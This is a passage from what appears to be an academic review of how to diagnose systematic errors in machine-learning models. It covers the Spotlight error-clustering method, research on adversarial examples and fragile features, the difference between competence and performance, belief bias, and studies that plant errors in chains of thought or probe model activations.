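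A feature that many failures share may be just as common among the successes. Suppose a model fails 60 of 1,000 problems, and 30 of the failures involve percentages. If 500 of the problems involve percentages, the model fails 6% of those and 6% of the rest. If only 100 do, it fails 30% of those and 3.3% of the rest.

The failures that suggested a feature can't also confirm it, because any set of failures will have something in common by chance. A good hypothesis predicts which new problems the model will get wrong and, if possible, what it will answer. For example, if a model always takes half, whatever fraction the problem states, it should give a total of 60 instead of 50 when Natalia sells 40 clips in April and a quarter as many in May. It should also answer correctly whenever the stated fraction is a half. If new problems confirm both predictions, they are much stronger evidence than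 a high error rate, since few other faults would produce those answers.

### Finding groups of errors with the Spotlight

Sometimes a tester has no idea which feature to look for. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the model's internal representation to group the errors. Just before its output, a network has turned each input into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Inputs that are alike in meaning tend to lie close together. The Spotlight looks for a region where the model does badly:

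1. Run the model on a labelled test set. For each input, record its point *x*ᵢ and its loss ℓᵢ, a score that is high if the model gave the correct answer a low probability.
2. Choose a center *μ* and a number *τ* that controls how narrow the region is. Give each input a weight that falls with its distance from the center:

$$k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\right)$$

3. Adjust *μ* and *τ* to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the total weight at or above a minimum *S*:

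$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i k_i\ge S$$

4. To find another region, multiply each loss by 1 − *k*ᵢ/max(*k*), so that inputs already in a region count for less, and search again.
5. Look at the inputs with the highest weights and try to work out what they have in common.

If *τ* is 0.25, an input at the center has a weight of 1, an input at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and an input at distance 2 has a weight of 0. Suppose the region contains three inputs with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.75 and losses of 2, 3 and 1. The weighted average loss is (2 + 2.25 + 0.75)/2.5, which equals 2.

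Without the minimum *S*, the search could shrink to the single worst input, which may just be mislabelled. The researchers set *S* to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. Almost all the individual Amazon reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled, such as one that called a CD "a waste of money" but had a high rating. The Spotlight instead found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. On a classifier that predicted people's gender from photographs, the Spotlight found side views, young children, shadowed faces, Black faces in poor lighting and Asian faces, although the Spotlight had no information about age or race.

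These systematic errors may not be errors of reasoning. The model that misjudged the Spanish reviews had trained only on English, so it probably couldn't read them. The Spotlight also looks for the worst available region, so it returns one for every model, and the tester still has to confirm the pattern on new inputs. The researchers compared their regions with those from a simpler clustering method, but they used the same data rather than new inputs.

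The method may miss the shortcuts that a tester most wants to find. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that has learned to recognize land and water backgrounds. Its internal representation may contain little information about the birds, so misclassified birds would not be grouped in a separate region of that representation.

### Whether image noise causes reasoning errors

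Tiny pixel changes that fool an image model look like proof that it follows a senseless rule. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the rule makes sense but relies on patterns that people can't see. They define a feature *f* as any number calculated from an image *x*. In a task with two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still does after the most damaging small change *δ*:

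$$\text{useful: } E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad\text{robust: } E\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A fragile feature is useful but not robust. To show that such features exist, the researchers ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and add faint noise that makes a trained model call it a cat.
2. Change the label to "cat". To a person, the photograph now looks like a mislabelled dog.
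3. Train a new model entirely on photographs like this.
4. Test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The second model must have learned a good deal from the noise, and it would have learned nothing useful if the noise had exploited only a quirk of the first model. It got 63.3% of ordinary photographs right when the researchers had picked the new labels at random, and 43.7% when they had given all images in a class the same wrong label. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. The 43.7% is the more convincing result, because in that version a model that learned what dogs look like would have called ordinary dogs cats.

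Shared fragile features could also explain why noise made with a surrogate often fools other models, as it did for models built on the same backbone. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, the first model's noise most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these features are as real as visible ones. They made sets of images that contained only robust or only fragile features, and trained networks on them with four learning methods, three of which used no labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of each method's usual accuracy, but those trained on fragile features kept as little as 31%. They conclude that fragile features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

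Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a representation than the representation can hold separately. Small changes to an input can exploit the overlap. In very small models, reducing superposition changed how easily noise fooled the model, and training against noise changed superposition. For a standard image network, they showed only the second effect. This account may be compatible with the one based on fragile features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training against noise makes a network abandon fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. On artificial data, the abandoned features were exactly the fragile ones.

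Arakelyan's thesis counts a model's vulnerability to image noise as a reasoning inconsistency because its minimal definition of reasoning covers everything a classifier does. With a definition that broad, calling the failure a reasoning error adds little information. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the rule the model learned meets the standard of ordinary training, which rewards any pattern that predicts the label. The rule is faulty only if the model's task is to name what a person would see.

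An image classifier's task is usually to identify what a picture shows. A dog with faint noise over it is still a dog, so a model that labels it as something else has made an error. But this is an error in recognizing the picture, whereas NLI and mathematics tests check for bad conclusions from information the model has already taken in. Results for recognition and reasoning should be kept separate, because a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

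### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) applies a distinction from psychology to adversarial tests. Competence is what a person or machine is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker may misunderstand a sentence in a noisy room without having forgotten the language. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines are fair only if both face similar constraints. For example, a network receives every pixel value exactly, while the human eye can't register very faint noise. People may therefore resist adversarial noise partly because they can't see it.

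Misread text, slips and lack of room limit a model's performance, while a faulty rule is a gap in its competence. GPT-4o's rise from 42% to 90% shows that it had an ability the first test didn't reveal. But testers could use this distinction to excuse any failure, so anyone who claims that a model has a hidden ability should name the conditions in which it will appear, which others can then check.

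People who can follow an argument still reason worse when its content misleads them. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One item gave the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true in real life but doesn't follow, since the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

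| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People who accepted it when it followed | 89% | 56% |
| People who accepted it when it did not follow | 71% | 10% |

The participants accepted valid conclusions more often than invalid ones in both columns, so they were not ignoring logic. A language model with the same pattern of errors might also have some grasp of the logic. The tester can check this by replacing the familiar words with invented ones. If accuracy recovers, the model can apply the rule, and the familiar content was interfering.

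Human errors can also be systematic. Arakelyan draws on the work of Ben-Zeev, who found that people's mistakes often come from deliberately following a rule. They either apply the rule to cases where it doesn't work or lack a check that would expose the contradiction. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger shows both faults, as would a model that always takes half.

### Looking inside the model

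Several studies from 2026 examine a model's internal calculations or interfere with its written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues recorded the attention that four open-weight models gave to each token of misspelled problems, and found that fragments of misspelled words received a disproportionate share. To test whether this caused the errors or merely accompanied them, they reran the misspelled problems while copying in parts of the model's calculation from the correctly spelled versions.

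Typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 34 points. Copying in the original numerical representations of the words recovered 56% of this loss, and copying in both the representations and the original attention recovered 71%. Copying in the attention alone made the loss 41% larger and also clearly hurt two of the other three models. The unusual attention was therefore not a simple fault to correct, and the models may have needed it to work out what the misspelled words were.

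Copying both parts perfectly should have recovered the whole loss, so the procedure probably disturbed the models. Each result also rests on only 100 problems. The amount of misplaced attention predicted the loss of accuracy poorly. Llama 3.1 8B gave misspelled fragments less attention on GSM8K than on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but its accuracy fell several times as much on GSM8K.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer, whereas cue tests check whether the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three small models followed the error, with their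 ordinary accuracy in parentheses. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

All three models followed more errors on the tests where they were less accurate. The DeepSeek model fits this pattern because it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K and followed fewer errors on MMLU, although Jia and Mu describe it as an exception because of that difference in errors followed. Overall, it followed far fewer errors than Llama despite its low accuracy, perhaps because its training in reasoning taught it to check its work.

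The exact rates are less reliable than this pattern. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators judged that Gemma had followed the error 24% of the time, while the study's labels gave 44%. The rate also varied with the kind of error. On hard arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of the altered numbers but only 18.6% of the false statements in words.

The effect of a planted error may also depend on whether the model wrote the reasoning itself. In Jia and Mu's study, Llama 3.1 8B followed only 12.4% of the errors planted in its own GSM8K reasoning. When Aravindan and Kejriwal planted errors in ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems, the same model's accuracy fell by 35 points. The studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

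When a model follows an error planted in its written reasoning, this shows that the text can change its answer, but not that the model would have made the error itself. A model that ignores the error may have solved the problem correctly inside its layers without needing the text. It is also hard to distinguish ignoring an error from correcting it. Among the planted errors that Gemma did not follow, the share classified as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that judged the responses.

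Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's behavior from its internal activations. Jia and Mu's best probe predicted whether Gemma would ignore a planted error with 79.4% accuracy, compared with about 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. But a successful probe may detect something that accompanies the behavior without causing it. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations along a single direction a probe had identified, the behavior didn't change. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error.

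One starter method in Štefánik and colleagues' competition is a probe that predicts whether a model will fail on altered problems. It was right 58% of the time, plus or minus about 7.5 points, so it may have been little better than guessing. The best starter method instead used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned.

Flawed labels can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. Jia and Mu first sorted Gemma's responses with a rule that searched for words such as "wait" and "actually", and a probe predicted the resulting labels with 99.9% accuracy. But the rule had often counted the wording of the planted errors as Gemma's own corrections, so the probe could score well by recognizing which kind of error the researchers had planted. After they relabelled the responses with a language model, the same kind of probe scored 75.0%.
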